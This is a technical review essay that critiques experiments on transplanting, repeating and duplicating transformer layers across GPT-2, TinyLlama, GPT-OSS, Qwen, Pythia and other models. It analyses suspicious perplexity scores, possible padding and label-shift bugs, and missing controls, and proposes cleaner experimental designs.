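Al-Zuraiqi explains the results with the causal attention hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, causal attention makes every layer process text from left to right, so each layer's output depends on its input in a predictable way, and the vectors stay consistent enough across depths for a block to work in a new position. Al-Zuraiqi cites the moderate effect of insertion position in these models as support, and contrasts it with weaker results on BERT and T5.

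Al-Zuraiqi also argues on practical grounds that the saved block contains everything needed to use it and outperforms methods that adapt the whole model. The paper concludes that trained layers can serve as transferable parts, which people could share, version and combine independently of the original data.

### Putting layers back into the model they came from

The donor and recipient start from the same pretrained weights, so GPT-2's layers go back into GPT-2 and TinyLlama's into TinyLlama. Al-Zuraiqi acknowledges that every transplant stayed within one model family and leaves transfer between families, such as Llama and Mistral, to future work. The paper still lists "cross-model transfer" among the method's advantages.

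Shared starting weights make the task much easier. The donor layers begin as exact copies of the recipient's own layers and differ from them only by a few minutes or less of training on a small amount of text. That training could still have disrupted the layers considerably, since it gave them an unfamiliar input and output. A score taken right after insertion would show how much of their old function survived.

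However, the published tests of direct replacement were run after recovery fine-tuning, which trains the whole donor and both neighbouring layers. These five layers are a large share of GPT-2's 12, and they could learn to predict WikiText well during fine-tuning even if step 2 had taught the donor nothing useful. The fine-tuning might also be repairing damage that step 2 caused.

Recovery fine-tuning also complicates the privacy argument, because it requires training text. If the recipient's owner uses text from the donor's domain, the recipient can learn the domain directly from that text. If the owner uses other text, the donor may lose some of what it learned. Al-Zuraiqi doesn't compare these two cases.

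A separate test of "lossless transfer" provides little evidence about whether a block can be trained alone and inserted into a model. Al-Zuraiqi measured each donor's perplexity, saved the donor to a file, loaded the file and measured again. The scores matched exactly, at 17.33 for GPT-2, 54.15 for TinyLlama and 34.56 for GPT-OSS. This confirms that the file stores the weights correctly, but a block of random weights would also pass the test.

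LoRA also produces a portable file. People routinely save its matrices and load them into another copy of the model, although Al-Zuraiqi's list of advantages marks LoRA as unable to deploy without the training data. LoRA's file is also far smaller than this method's, since in one of the GPT-2 experiments LoRA trained only 0.24% as many parameters as the model contains.

### Two scores for LoRA

The most damaging conflict is between two of Al-Zuraiqi's own experiments on GPT-2. Besides the method comparison above, the paper has a second comparison that also records memory and power use. Both use 1,000 training samples:

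| Method | Perplexity, method comparison | Perplexity, memory and power comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Donor | 17.33 | 27.99 (direct replacement), 38.68 (bridges) |
| LoRA | 668.40 | 38.51 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1,352.05 | 35.50 |

Perplexity is 17 times higher in one experiment than in the other for LoRA, and 38 times higher for full fine-tuning. The donor's advantage over LoRA shrinks from 38.6-fold to about 1.4-fold with direct replacement, and disappears with bridges.

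The LoRA setups differed in size, training 1.29% of the parameters in the method comparison and 0.24% in the other. But a larger LoRA should, if anything, fit the text better, and the size difference can't explain the scores for full fine-tuning, which trains every parameter in both cases.

Al-Zuraiqi attributes the score of 1,352.05 to severe overfitting, meaning that the model memorized the small training set and got worse on everything else. The second comparison contradicts this, because full fine-tuning on 1,000 samples scored 35.50 there with no sign of collapse. A problem with the baselines in the method comparison seems more likely, either in their training or in how the program scored them.

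In the method comparison, the donor took 12.8 seconds on GPT-2 and LoRA took 29.8. This speed advantage also disappears in the memory and power comparison, where direct replacement took 40.7 seconds, LoRA 32.1 and full fine-tuning 31.2.

The 12.8 seconds probably cover only step 2, when the program runs three layers instead of 12. In the method comparison, the donor trained 17.1% of GPT-2's parameters, exactly the share in three layers, which also suggests that the time covers only step 2. Direct replacement trains five layers.

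The score of 17.33 may therefore come from the donor alone, run between its embedding and its output head before any transplant. The same score appears in the file-loading test, which fits that reading, though the score could also come from a complete GPT-2 in which only the three donor layers had been trained. If it does come from the donor alone, the paper's largest claimed advantage compares a three-layer model with complete ones and does not involve a transplant.

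The 1.4-fold advantage is therefore the better estimate, and it may not come from modularity either. A donor gets five epochs of training by itself and then up to five more during recovery, while the other methods get five in total by default. Training a moderate number of layers may also suit a small dataset better than training all of them. Al-Zuraiqi could have checked both explanations by training the same five layers without extracting them, for the same total number of updates. The Top-K baseline is the closest to this test, but it chooses parameters by their gradients, and on GPT-2 it did worse than no training.

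### Baselines that are too high

The untrained models' scores are suspicious too. Radford and colleagues reported that the smallest GPT-2, without training on WikiText, had a perplexity of 29.41 on the smaller version of that dataset and 37.50 on the larger one. *From Retrieval to Generation* (2025) also gives 37.5 for the larger version. Al-Zuraiqi's 697.76 is more than 18 times that figure.

Perplexities from different experiments are never perfectly comparable. Radford and colleagues cleaned up formatting in the text, and their model could read up to 1,024 tokens at once, while Al-Zuraiqi's samples average 156. Less context makes prediction harder. In Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, GPT-2 Large scored 19.44 when the text was cut into separate pieces of 1,024 tokens, and 16.44 when nearly every prediction had at least 512 tokens of context. Al-Zuraiqi's short samples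 would have a larger effect than this, but they are very unlikely to raise perplexity 18-fold.

TinyLlama's baseline is even stranger. The model has nine times as many parameters as GPT-2, yet its untrained perplexity of 1,493.16 is more than twice GPT-2's. GPT-OSS's baseline is easier to explain, since OpenAI trained the model further to reason and converse in a special format, which may have made it worse at predicting plain articles.

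The donor's own scores are no more consistent. Each row of this table comes from an experiment with donors trained on WikiText:

| Experiment | GPT-2 | TinyLlama | GPT-OSS-20B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insertion at several depths (best depth) | 3.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insertion of one to three donors (one donor) | 4.23 | 54.24 | 29.27 |
| Method comparison | 17.33 | 54.15 | 34.56 |
| Direct replacement against bridges (1,000 samples) | 27.99 | – | – |
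| Cross-domain test (source text) | 558.1 | 1,083.1 | 11,932.4 |

GPT-2's highest score is about 160 times its lowest. Some variation is reasonable, because the experiments insert donors at different depths and the cross-domain test uses harder text. But a perplexity of 3.50 would mean that, for a small 2019 model after about a minute of training, predicting a token of Wikipedia text was on average as hard as picking among three or four equally likely tokens. Radford and colleagues' largest GPT-2, with more than 12 times as many parameters, scored 17.48 on the larger WikiText collection.

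### Could padding explain the low scores?

Programs usually process several texts at once and add filler tokens, called padding, to the shorter ones so that all are the same length. A correct program leaves the padding out of the loss. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, which Al-Zuraiqi used, the programmer does this by giving each padding token the label −100. The library doesn't set these labels automatically for GPT-2, and in a 2020 discussion reposted as Lightrun's *huggingface transformers pad token for gpt2 and openaigpt models*, the developer Patrick von Platen told users to set them themselves.

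Al-Zuraiqi set the maximum length to 512 tokens. Suppose that the program padded every sample to this length and counted the padding, and that the model learned to predict the padding perfectly. On average, 156 of the 512 tokens would be real text and the other 356 would add nothing to the loss. If the model had a perplexity of 60 on the real text, the reported perplexity would be

60^(156/512) = e^(4.09 × 0.305) ≈ 3.5.

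This matches GPT-2's best score, but the match alone is not evidence, because 60 is an assumed value and other values would give different results. The size of the scores suggests that padding was counted, but only the code that computed them could confirm this.

The same formula suggests that the memory and power comparison did not have this problem. If 27.99 included perfectly predicted padding in the same proportion, GPT-2's perplexity on the real text would be about 56,000, slightly worse than guessing at random from its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Scores between 28 and 39 are about as expected for GPT-2 with the padding left out, which is another reason to trust this comparison more than the others.

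Mistakenly counting padding tokens could explain the high baselines as well as the low perplexities after training. GPT-2 has no padding token, so programmers usually reuse the token that marks the end of a text. An untrained GPT-2 would probably assign a low probability to hundreds of these in a row. Its overall perplexity would be 697.76 if its perplexity on the real text were 60 and it gave each padding token a probability of about 1 in 2,000.

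But this doesn't explain why LoRA and full fine-tuning also scored so badly in the method comparison. If their training had counted padding, they would have learned to predict it too. Padding could account for the whole pattern only if the donor's training code counted it, the other methods' training code left it out, and the scoring counted it for all of them. That is possible, since the donor needs its own training code, but speculative.

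Padding can't explain the perplexities of 1.00. A score that rounds to 1.00 requires an average loss below 0.005. Even if 70% of the tokens were padding and added no loss, the perplexity on the real text would have to be below 1.02. A model would have to predict almost every token of unseen articles with near certainty, which no language model can do.

Either the test text had appeared in the training data, or the model had access to the answers. The second could have happened if Al-Zuraiqi's custom training setup used the same tokens as both input and labels without shifting the labels by one position. Hugging Face's own models do this shift internally, so programmers pass them identical input and labels. Without the shift, the block would only have to repeat the token it had just read. This too is a guess. Whatever the cause, the scores of 1.00 don't measure next-token prediction, and conclusions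 that rest on them need another experiment.

### How the paper describes GPT-OSS

Some smaller discrepancies concern the largest model, GPT-OSS. Al-Zuraiqi lists its stream width as 4,096, but OpenAI gives it as 2,880. (Its 64 query heads, with 64 dimensions each, have a combined width of 4,096.) The method requires matching widths for a transplant, though the discrepancy may be only an error in the write-up. The paper also lists version 4.36.0 of the Transformers library, which came out in December 2023 and has no built-in support for GPT-OSS, released in August 2025. The software list must therefore be wrong or incomplete.

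More importantly, the reported parameter counts suggest that the output head was trained along with the three layers in GPT-OSS and TinyLlama. By OpenAI's figures, three layers of GPT-OSS hold about 2.47 billion parameters, or 11.8% of the model, but Al-Zuraiqi reports training 14.6%, or about 3.05 billion. The difference is almost exactly the 0.58 billion parameters in the output head. In TinyLlama, three layers make up 12.0% of the model, and adding the head gives the reported 18.0%. In GPT-2, the embedding and the head share one matrix, so freezing the embedding also freezes the head, and the reported share matches three layers alone.

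The written procedure trains only the donor layers, so the program may have counted the head's parameters without updating them. But if the head did train, it could have learned much of the new text itself. Transplanting only the three donor layers would then lose what the head had learned, while a test that kept the trained head would measure more than those layers.

### Transfer to other kinds of text

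Al-Zuraiqi also tested donors trained on WikiText on a different kind of text. The paper defines the transfer penalty as the percentage change in perplexity between the source text and the target text:

| Model | Source perplexity | Target perplexity | Transfer penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 558.1 | 732.9 | +31.3% |
| TinyLlama | 1,083.1 | 1,886.6 | +74.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11,932.4 | 1,878.8 | −84.3% |

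GPT-OSS did better on the target text than on the source text. Al-Zuraiqi suggests that large models form more abstract representations, and that they overfit when a donor is trained on limited data, in a way that shows up only on the source domain. He reports that the pattern held for Wikipedia text, computer code and medical text.

The absolute perplexities make it hard to see this result as successful transfer. On its source text, the GPT-OSS donor has a perplexity of 11,932.4, 30 times that of the untrained model in the method comparison. Al-Zuraiqi attributes the high values to a harder test set, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, a model with perplexity this high barely predicts the text, and an 84.3% improvement still leaves the perplexity at 1,878.8.

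The penalty also reflects both the effect of the donor and the difficulty of the text. Code, for instance, is often more predictable than prose, so a model's perplexity can fall from prose to code without any transfer. Testing the original model on the same two test sets would check for this. If its perplexity also falls by 84%, the donor did not cause the improvement.

### What a clean experiment would need

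A better version would first confirm that an unmodified GPT-2 scores close to the published figures on a standard WikiText test set, with padding excluded and the labels shifted correctly. Until it does, the size of any improvement can't be interpreted.

The next requirement is a set of controls that all get the same recovery fine-tuning, on the same text, with the same five trainable layers:

| What goes in the three donor positions | What the comparison with the donor would show |
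| --- | --- |
| The recipient's original layers | Whether training the block alone helped at all |
| The original layers, first trained in place on the donor's text for as long as the donor | Whether training alone is as good as training inside the model |
| Layers with random weights | How much the layers' earlier training contributes |
| Nothing (the model has three fewer layers) | Whether the recipient needs a block there |

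The first of these matters most, because if GPT-2's original layers also reach a perplexity of about 28 after recovery fine-tuning, the donor's separate training contributed nothing. Scoring every version before recovery fine-tuning as well would distinguish what the inserted block can already do from what the five layers learn during fine-tuning.

The experiment should also vary the input that the block trains on. One donor could train on raw embeddings, as Al-Zuraiqi's do, and another on the vectors that the recipient's lower layers produce, as in *Greedy Local Learning*. If the second works as soon as it is inserted and the first doesn't, the obstacle is the unfamiliar input rather than separate training itself. *Puzzle* trains a block to imitate an existing one, which is less suitable here because a block that only copies the old one can't add new knowledge.

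*When Does Blockwise Additivity Break?* (2026) measures its results more carefully. It examines whether the effects of replacing single blocks add up when several are replaced at once, and one of its tests uses Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with 24 layers. The study reports the unmodified model's accuracy and perplexity, repeats the final training with two random seeds, and estimates uncertainty by resampling the test examples. The final training uses about 16 million tokens, roughly 100 times as many as in Al-Zuraiqi's 1,000 samples.

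Finally, the donor and recipient should come from checkpoints that have clearly diverged, and the recovery text should come from outside the donor's domain, which would then be used only for testing. If the recipient improved on that domain but the same recipient with its original layers did not, the knowledge must have come from the block.

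## How much does the insertion position matter?

The result of a transplant could depend on the extraction position, the insertion position or the distance between them, so separating their effects requires varying both positions. Al-Zuraiqi varied only the insertion position, taking every donor from a third of the way up the stack and inserting the same trained file into the recipient at four or five different depths.

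In all three models, perplexity after recovery fine-tuning was lowest at the earliest position and highest at the last:

| Model | Donor's original layers | Insertion positions | Best | Worst | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 (12 layers) | 4–6 | 1, 4, 7, 10 | 3.50 (position 1) | 9.58 (position 10) | 5.52 |
| TinyLlama (22 layers) | 7–9 | 3, 7, 11, 15, 18 | 1.00 (position 3) | 1.63 (position 18) | 1.16 |
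| GPT-OSS-20B (24 layers) | 8–10 | 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 | 1.00 (position 4) | 3.88 (position 20) | 1.59 |

Since scores of 1.00 can't reflect real next-token prediction, these numbers are at best a guide to which positions are better.

Most of the damage happens at the last position. GPT-OSS's mean score implies that its three middle positions averaged about 1.02, barely worse than its best score. For GPT-2, the published mean and variance imply scores of about 3.75 at position 4 and 5.25 at position 7.

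Distance from the layers' original position doesn't fully explain GPT-2's scores. The donor's layers came from position 4, but inserting them at position 1 gave a slightly better score. Perplexity was also about 50% higher at position 7 than at position 1, although both are three layers away from position 4.

GPT-2's worst score may also come from a different procedure. If positions are counted from 0, a three-layer block doesn't fit at position 10 of a 12-layer model, because only positions 10 and 11 are left. If Al-Zuraiqi counted from 1 in this test, the block filled the top three positions, and direct replacement would have had no layer above it to train during recovery. Otherwise the program must have shortened the block or lengthened the model.

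At any depth, a block that overwrites layers also removes whatever those layers did, so a bad score may come from losing the old layers rather than from the donor block working poorly there. Running the random-weights control at each position would measure the effect of removing them separately.

### Ratios instead of variance

Al-Zuraiqi measures the effect of position by the variance of perplexity, calls TinyLlama's variance remarkably low, and uses the same statistic to argue that decoder-only models tolerate moves better than BERT. But variance depends heavily on a model's baseline perplexity. If one model's perplexity rises from 2 to 3 between two positions and another's rises from 20 to 30, both increase by 50%, but the variances are 0.25 and 25.

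The ratio of the worst perplexity to the best avoids this problem. It is the exponential of the difference in average loss, so a given ratio means the same extra loss per token at any baseline.

| Model | Variance of perplexity | Worst ÷ best | Extra loss per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 5.94 | 2.74 | 1.01 |
| TinyLlama | 0.058 | 1.63 | 0.49 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.31 | 3.88 | 1.36 |

By this measure GPT-OSS is the most sensitive of the three, although its variance is less than a quarter of GPT-2's. TinyLlama is still the least sensitive, but its extra loss is about half of GPT-2's, while its variance is only about a hundredth of GPT-2's. If the scores include padding, the real ratios are larger, because padding is easy to predict and so shrinks every difference in average loss.

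### Why early positions work best

Al-Zuraiqi offers three explanations:

- Early layers receive vectors that are still close to the embeddings, which suits a donor trained on embeddings.
- Training on frozen embeddings teaches the donor to process "standard" vectors, which resemble the output of early layers.
- Late layers contain features specific to the pretraining task, and these conflict with the donor's output.

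The first two reduce to a simpler idea, that the donor works best where its input resembles its training input. This idea doesn't require early positions to be special. Al-Zuraiqi trained every donor directly on embeddings, so the advice to insert early may apply only to donors trained that way.

The third explanation is less convincing, because the donor and the recipient were both trained on next-token prediction. If anything, the donor's output should suit late positions, because it went straight to the output head during the donor's separate training and nearly does so again near the top of the stack. But GPT-2 did worst where this match is closest. So if the training conditions explain the results, unfamiliar input must do more harm than familiar output can offset. That is plausible, since a block that processes its input incorrectly produces little useful output.

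The linear bridges are also consistent with the simpler explanation. Their distance from the identity map ranged from 17 to 24 across insertion positions, reaching 24.40 at TinyLlama's position 18. (By the same measure, the identity matrix for TinyLlama's 2,048-number stream has a size of about 45.) Al-Zuraiqi interprets this to mean that late-layer vectors need a larger correction to suit donors trained on embeddings. But these figures don't separate the bridge before the donor from the bridge after it. If the input is the problem, the first bridge should account for most of the increase in distance.

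A better test would train several donors from the same GPT-2 layers, each on vectors from a different depth, and insert each of them at positions 1, 4 and 8:

| Donor's training input | Best position if training input decides | Best position if early places are better for any donor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embeddings | 1 | 1 |
| Output of layer 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Output of layer 7 | 8 | 1 |

Al-Zuraiqi's experiment covers only the first row, where both explanations predict the same result. Testing the donor trained on mid-depth vectors would distinguish between them, especially if it were scored before recovery fine-tuning could repair the mismatch.

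### Two and three donors

Al-Zuraiqi also inserted several donors into one recipient. These are the perplexities:

| Model | One donor | Two donors | Three donors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 4.23 | 6.76 | 18.91 |
| TinyLlama | 54.24 | 43.60 | 57.44 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29.27 | 29.17 | – |

Al-Zuraiqi concludes that one or two donors work best, and that larger models tolerate several donors better than GPT-2 does. But three donors of three layers each would replace nine of GPT-2's 12 layers, compared with nine of TinyLlama's 22. GPT-2's steep decline may just reflect how little of the original model remains. For GPT-OSS, the difference between one donor and two is 0.3%, which is too small to conclude that two is best.

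The donors were all trained on the same kind of text, so the second one added no new subject matter. TinyLlama's improvement with two donors could come from having more layers to train during recovery. Testing whether separate skills can coexist would require donors from different domains, and Al-Zuraiqi leaves that to future work.

The evidence on spacing is weaker still. Al-Zuraiqi reports that widely spaced donors did better, and suggests that the recipient needs several of its own layers between them to restore a coherent stream. But the example compares two donors, at positions 3 and 15, with three donors, at positions 7, 8 and 9, so both number and spacing change. Three-layer blocks at 7, 8 and 9 would also overlap. A fair comparison would always use two donors and keep their average depth the same, for instance at positions 3 and 15, then 5 and 13, then 7 and 11.

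### Running a block on its own output

Repeating a block within its own model avoids several of these complications, because the copy uses the same coordinates as the rest of the model, needs no separate training and overwrites nothing. The copy still runs on input from the wrong depth, because it receives the original block's output.

The idea began with Goliath-120b, a model that a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face released in November 2023. It was built by alternating overlapping segments of two fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, so the stream went back seven or eight layers at each join. David Noel Ng, who was experimenting with language models on two gaming graphics cards at home, was surprised that it worked at all.

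In *LLM Neuroanatomy*, Ng (2026) tried repeating each of the 3,240 possible blocks of consecutive layers in Qwen2-72B, an 80-layer model from Alibaba. Ng scored each modified model on mental arithmetic, such as finding the cube root of a 14-digit number, and on predicting how strongly people in a social scenario would feel various emotions. Repeating layers 45 to 51 worked best. On the second pass, layer 45 receives the output of layer 51 instead of layer 44, so its input comes from seven layers deeper than usual.

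In mid-2024 Ng applied this repetition to a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-72B, without changing any weights, and submitted the result to Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, where it took first place. The average score over six benchmarks rose by about 1.1 points, to 44.75. Ng reports this as a 2.61% improvement, which is relative to the old score. Scores rose by about 3.6 points on MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning, and by 2.9 on hard math problems, but fell by 1.7 on following instructions.

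By contrast, performance collapsed when Sun and colleagues repeated a central layer of Llama 2. Their copies replaced other layers, whereas Ng's model kept all its original layers and gained seven copies.

Repeating a single middle layer of Qwen2-72B almost always made the model worse. Ng concluded that middle layers form circuits, groups of layers that carry out a complete operation together, so repeating them helps only when the whole group is repeated.

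The follow-up weakens this conclusion. In *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026), Ng tested Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers. Four configurations offered the best trade-off between size and performance, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Layers that run twice | Extra layers | Change in math score | Change in emotion score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 33 | 1 | +0.018 | +0.095 |
| 31–33 | 3 | +0.021 | +0.097 |
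| 30–34 | 5 | +0.028 | +0.098 |
| 26–33 | 8 | +0.028 | +0.101 |

Repeating layer 33 alone gives 94% of the largest gain in the emotion score. Ng still interprets the table as evidence for a small circuit around layers 30 to 34, but if that circuit were indivisible, repeating only one of its layers should do little.

Ng argues that blocks can run on their own output because the middle layers share one representation, independent of language and format. To test this, Ng compared the stream's vectors for four sentences: a fact and a line of poetry, each in English and Chinese. Averaged over all layers, the cosine similarity was 0.920 between a sentence and its translation, and 0.882 between different sentences in the same language. After Ng subtracted the average of the four vectors at each layer, translations stayed similar in the middle of the stack, while different sentences in the same language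 pointed in opposing directions. But the subtraction would make some of the vectors oppose each other anyway, because it makes them sum to zero. Four sentences is also a very small sample, though the result agrees with what Sun and colleagues inferred from rearranging middle layers.

### The risk of lucky configurations

Trying thousands of configurations on a few questions will always turn up some that look good. If none of the 3,240 blocks had any real effect, and chance shifted each score independently with a standard error of 0.05, the highest-scoring block would still gain about 0.18 on average. Ng's scores are correlated, because neighbouring blocks share most of their layers and all blocks were tested on the same questions, so the largest gain from chance would be smaller. The correlation also means that a large region of good scores on Ng's heatmaps doesn't amount to many separate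 confirmations.

Ng guarded against this by keeping the leaderboard's benchmarks out of the search, which makes the Qwen2-72B result fairly convincing even though the improvement was modest. That safeguard doesn't cover the choice of model, because Ng had tried smaller models first and never found one repeated region that helped them across tasks.

For Qwen3.5-27B, Ng searched with 16 math questions and 16 social scenarios, then retested 397 selected configurations on 120 questions and 139 scenarios. In the search, the best single block raised the sum of the math and emotion scores by 0.210. In the retest, the best configuration of any kind raised it by 0.129. The whole decline was in math, where the gain fell from 0.120 to 0.028, while the gain in the emotion score rose slightly, from 0.090 to 0.101. Some of the drop in math may come from a change in the questions, since the smaller set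 leaned toward cube roots and half of the larger set was square roots. The 0.129 gain may also be an overestimate, because it is the highest of 397 scores.

The search on the small set also missed good candidates. In that search, repeating a single layer never raised the emotion score by more than 0.013, but repeating layer 33 raised it by 0.095 on the larger set. Sixteen scenarios are evidently too few to rank layers reliably, unless something else changed between the two runs.

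In a later model, a large gain on a small test did not carry over to larger tests. *Qwen3.8 27B RYS GGUF* applies Ng's method to layers 16–19, and its model page lists an increase from 58.8% to 70.6% on a reasoning test. That test has 17 prompts, so the increase is two more correct answers. On 1,006 function-calling tasks, accuracy rose by only 0.6 percentage points (p = 0.54), and on the 139 social scenarios the score fell slightly.

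Other experiments do support the general finding. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) repeated ranges of layers in frozen models, using interpolation to keep the residual stream stable, and found modest but consistent gains on several benchmarks. It is less clear which layers to repeat. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) reports that the best four-layer blocks to loop were usually in the middle, although those models were trained further with the loop in place. *CircuitProbe* (2026) gives layers 7–9 as the useful block for Qwen2.5-32B and layers 12–14 for Devstral-24B, and no known rule predicts either. Layers 7–9 are in the first sixth of Qwen2.5-32B's stack, which is hard to reconcile with Ng's claim in a later post that the method Ng used works only in the middle and that repeating early layers breaks the model.

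### Duplicating the first layers

In *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) found the largest gains from duplicating layers at the very bottom of the stack. They took four Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, placed extra copies of one layer directly after the original, and tested the models on ten tasks from BIG-bench, a broad collection of language tests. They call the copied units attention layers, but their estimate that one copy adds about 1/N to the running time of an N-layer model suggests that they copied whole layers.

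Adding one copy of a layer from the first tenth of the stack raised scores by an average of 8.8% relative to the original model. Copies of middle layers had mixed effects, and copies of late layers mostly lowered scores. In two larger models, duplicating the first layer raised scores by 8.4% (Pythia-6.9B) and 6.8% (Llama-3.1-8B).

Some of these tasks have very few questions. Duplicating the first layer of the 160-million-parameter Pythia raised its score from 0.25 to 0.34 on a task that asks for the word that doesn't belong, which is about eight more correct answers out of 86. On a task with 50 questions, the score rose from 0.38 to 0.44, or three more correct answers. Relative changes also make small gains on low scores look large. The paper is inconsistent about the gain on the 86-question task. Elsewhere it gives the gain from one copy as 7%, but a rise from 0.25 to 0.34 is 36%.

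Eyal and colleagues also compared attention patterns before and after duplication, and found that attention shifted in ways that favoured the correct answer. However, they looked only at questions that the original model got wrong and the altered model got right, so some shift toward the correct answer was almost guaranteed.

Their fine-tuning experiment is stronger evidence. They froze the Pythia models and trained an output layer to answer questions about a passage, using tens of thousands of examples. In one version, a small network also learned how to mix the stream before and after the extra copy. It used the copy almost fully when the copied layer was near the bottom, and much less when it was higher up. Duplicating an early layer also helped when they fixed the mixture in advance, so the small network's extra parameters can't fully explain the benefit.

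This is surprising, given how badly models do without their first layer or with their first two layers swapped. Duplication is a gentler change, because the original first layer still runs in its usual place and the copy's input comes from only one layer deeper than usual. It's also possible that the copy makes ordinary text prediction worse while helping the model choose between a few given answers. Eyal and colleagues don't report perplexity, which would show whether this happens. Ng's arithmetic questions require the model to produce a number instead of choosing an answer, so damage from early repetition might show up there more easily.

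Nor does a gain from repetition prove that a layer does its usual work a second time. If g(x) is what a layer adds to the stream, running it twice gives

x + g(x) + g(x + g(x)).

If the layer responds only weakly to its own output, this is close to x + 2g(x), which is running the layer once and doubling its contribution. Doubling the contribution of layer 33 of Qwen3.5-27B, or of the first layer of Pythia, would therefore be a useful control. If it gave the same improvement as the second pass, the model would have benefited from a stronger contribution, and the improvement would be little evidence about whether the layer can work at another depth.

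## Do layers keep their function when copied between related checkpoints?

When Ng repeated a block inside one model, the copy used the same coordinates as the layers around it. Copying layers into another checkpoint is a harder test because that checkpoint may use different coordinates. The mildest version copies layers between two models fine-tuned differently from the same pretrained weights. If the layers stay at their original depth and the combined model isn't trained further, there is no training to correct a mismatch.

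A layer starts with pretrained weights θ₀, which fine-tuning changes to θ₀ + a in the donor and θ₀ + b in the recipient. Copying the donor's layer over the recipient's replaces b with a and leaves θ₀ unchanged. The recipient therefore already had most of the layer's function, so the transplant tests only whether the fine-tuned changes to that layer still work without the changes to the donor's other layers.

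### Choosing a span of layers

Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*. They used six sets of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters: three from the Ministral family, two from Qwen and one from Llama. Each set has a base model, an instruction-tuned version and a reasoning version trained to work through problems at length. They copied layers from the reasoning model (the donor) into the instruction-tuned model (the recipient), and used the base model only to choose the layers.

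The selection method comes from neuroscience, where researchers arrange brain regions along an axis according to how similarly they connect to the rest of the brain. For a language model it works like this:

1. Run the base and reasoning models on 87 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and record vectors at 11 points in every layer.
2. Score the similarity of every pair of points with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two sets of vectors arrange the same tokens and ignores rotations.
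3. Reduce the table of similarities to coordinates, so that points with similar relationships to the rest of the model end up close together.
4. Align the reasoning model's coordinates with the base model's, average the first one within each layer, and take the absolute difference between the two models.
5. Smooth the differences over three layers and pick the longest run of neighbouring layers that stay above 70% of the maximum.

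The resulting spans cover 15–35% of the stack and don't coincide with the layers whose weights changed most. Across layers, the median rank correlation between the two measures was −0.014.

The rule for selecting layers is sensitive to its settings. In Llama, a threshold of 70% selected 15 of the 32 layers, so the researchers raised it to 85% to get eight. In the 8-billion-parameter Ministral, lowering the threshold to 60% moves the span from layers 25–31 to layers 2–9. Using the instruction-tuned model as the reference instead of the base model gives an entirely different span in all three Ministral sets. The brain analogy doesn't show which choice is right, so only the transplant results can justify these spans.

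### Six transplants

The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the transplant, averaged over three runs. MATH-87 is the set of 87 problems used to choose the layers. AIME is a difficult American high-school competition with 30 problems each year.

| Recipient | Layers copied | MATH-87 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral 3B | 16–24 of 26 | 78.9 → 82.8 | 26.7 → 35.8 | 13.1 → 25.0 |
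| Qwen 7B | 12–18 of 28 | 78.2 → 78.9 | 11.9 → 17.5 | 10.0 → 17.5 |
| Ministral 8B | 25–31 of 34 | 83.1 → 83.9 | 35.6 → 43.1 | 27.2 → 29.7 |
| Llama 8B | 15–22 of 32 | 41.0 → 47.9 | 5.0 → 3.1 | 0.8 → 1.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 25–31 of 48 | 74.3 → 78.2 | 14.2 → 19.4 | 13.3 → 17.2 |
| Ministral 14B | 16–21 of 40 | 86.2 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 47.5 | 31.4 → 35.6 |

Layer numbers start from 0. The average gains are 3.2, 4.2 and 5.1 percentage points, and all three confidence intervals exclude zero. These intervals reflect only the randomness in the models' answers, because every run used the same problems.

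Lee and colleagues also transplanted windows of the same width at other positions in the stack. On average, transplants that did not overlap the chosen span lowered accuracy, and accuracy rose steadily as the overlap grew. The chosen span gave higher accuracy than the average of the other positions in all 18 combinations of model and test, but the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in only eight.

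That average is easy to beat because it includes windows at the bottom and top of the stack, where changing layers does a lot of damage even within one model. A window in the exact middle is a fairer baseline. In Ministral 14B, the middle window is the chosen span. In the other five models, the chosen span beat the middle window in 13 of 15 comparisons and by 6.8 points on average.

A model can score higher overall and still make new mistakes, so the researchers also tracked individual problems. Models that received the chosen span still solved 91.9% of the problems they had solved before, compared with 82.2% for recipients of transplants that missed the span. They also solved 18.1% of the problems they had previously failed, compared with 10.0%. Some of these changes are due to chance, because the models sample their answers and even an unaltered recipient would lose and gain a few problems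 on a second try. The gap between the two kinds of transplant is therefore more informative than the 91.9% alone.

Copying layers made Llama and Ministral 14B slightly worse on AIME 2024. On the 413 MATH-500 problems not used for selection, five recipients improved by 0.7 to 3.6 points, but Ministral 14B lost 1.0. Choosing spans with AIME problems instead worked hardly better than chance. On the problems used to choose them, these spans beat the average of three random ones in three of six models for AIME 2024 and one of six for AIME 2025, compared with five of six for MATH-87. Lee and colleagues suggest that the method needs problems the models can mostly solve. That may be right, but so far the method has worked well with only one of the three sets of math problems.

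### Are longer answers enough?

Reasoning training makes a model write longer solutions, with more intermediate steps and checks, and on average the transplants carried over some of this tendency. The extra length could raise scores even if the recipient model gained no new skill.

To test this, Lee and colleagues ran five of the recipients without a transplant and added the word "Wait" whenever a model stopped before a target length, so that it kept writing. On AIME, the transplant scored higher than forced continuation at both target lengths tested in four of the five models. Qwen 14B, for instance, scored 13.6% on AIME 2024 by itself, 11.1% and 10.0% when forced to continue, and 22.2% with the transplant. Llama stayed near zero throughout. The results on MATH-87 were less clear, with the shorter target scoring slightly higher than the transplant in Ministral 8B and 14B.

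So generating more text does not explain the gains on hard problems. The copied layers could still have transferred a habit, such as checking a result at the right moment, rather than mathematical knowledge. Adding "Wait" at an arbitrary point doesn't imitate such a habit, so it can't rule this out.

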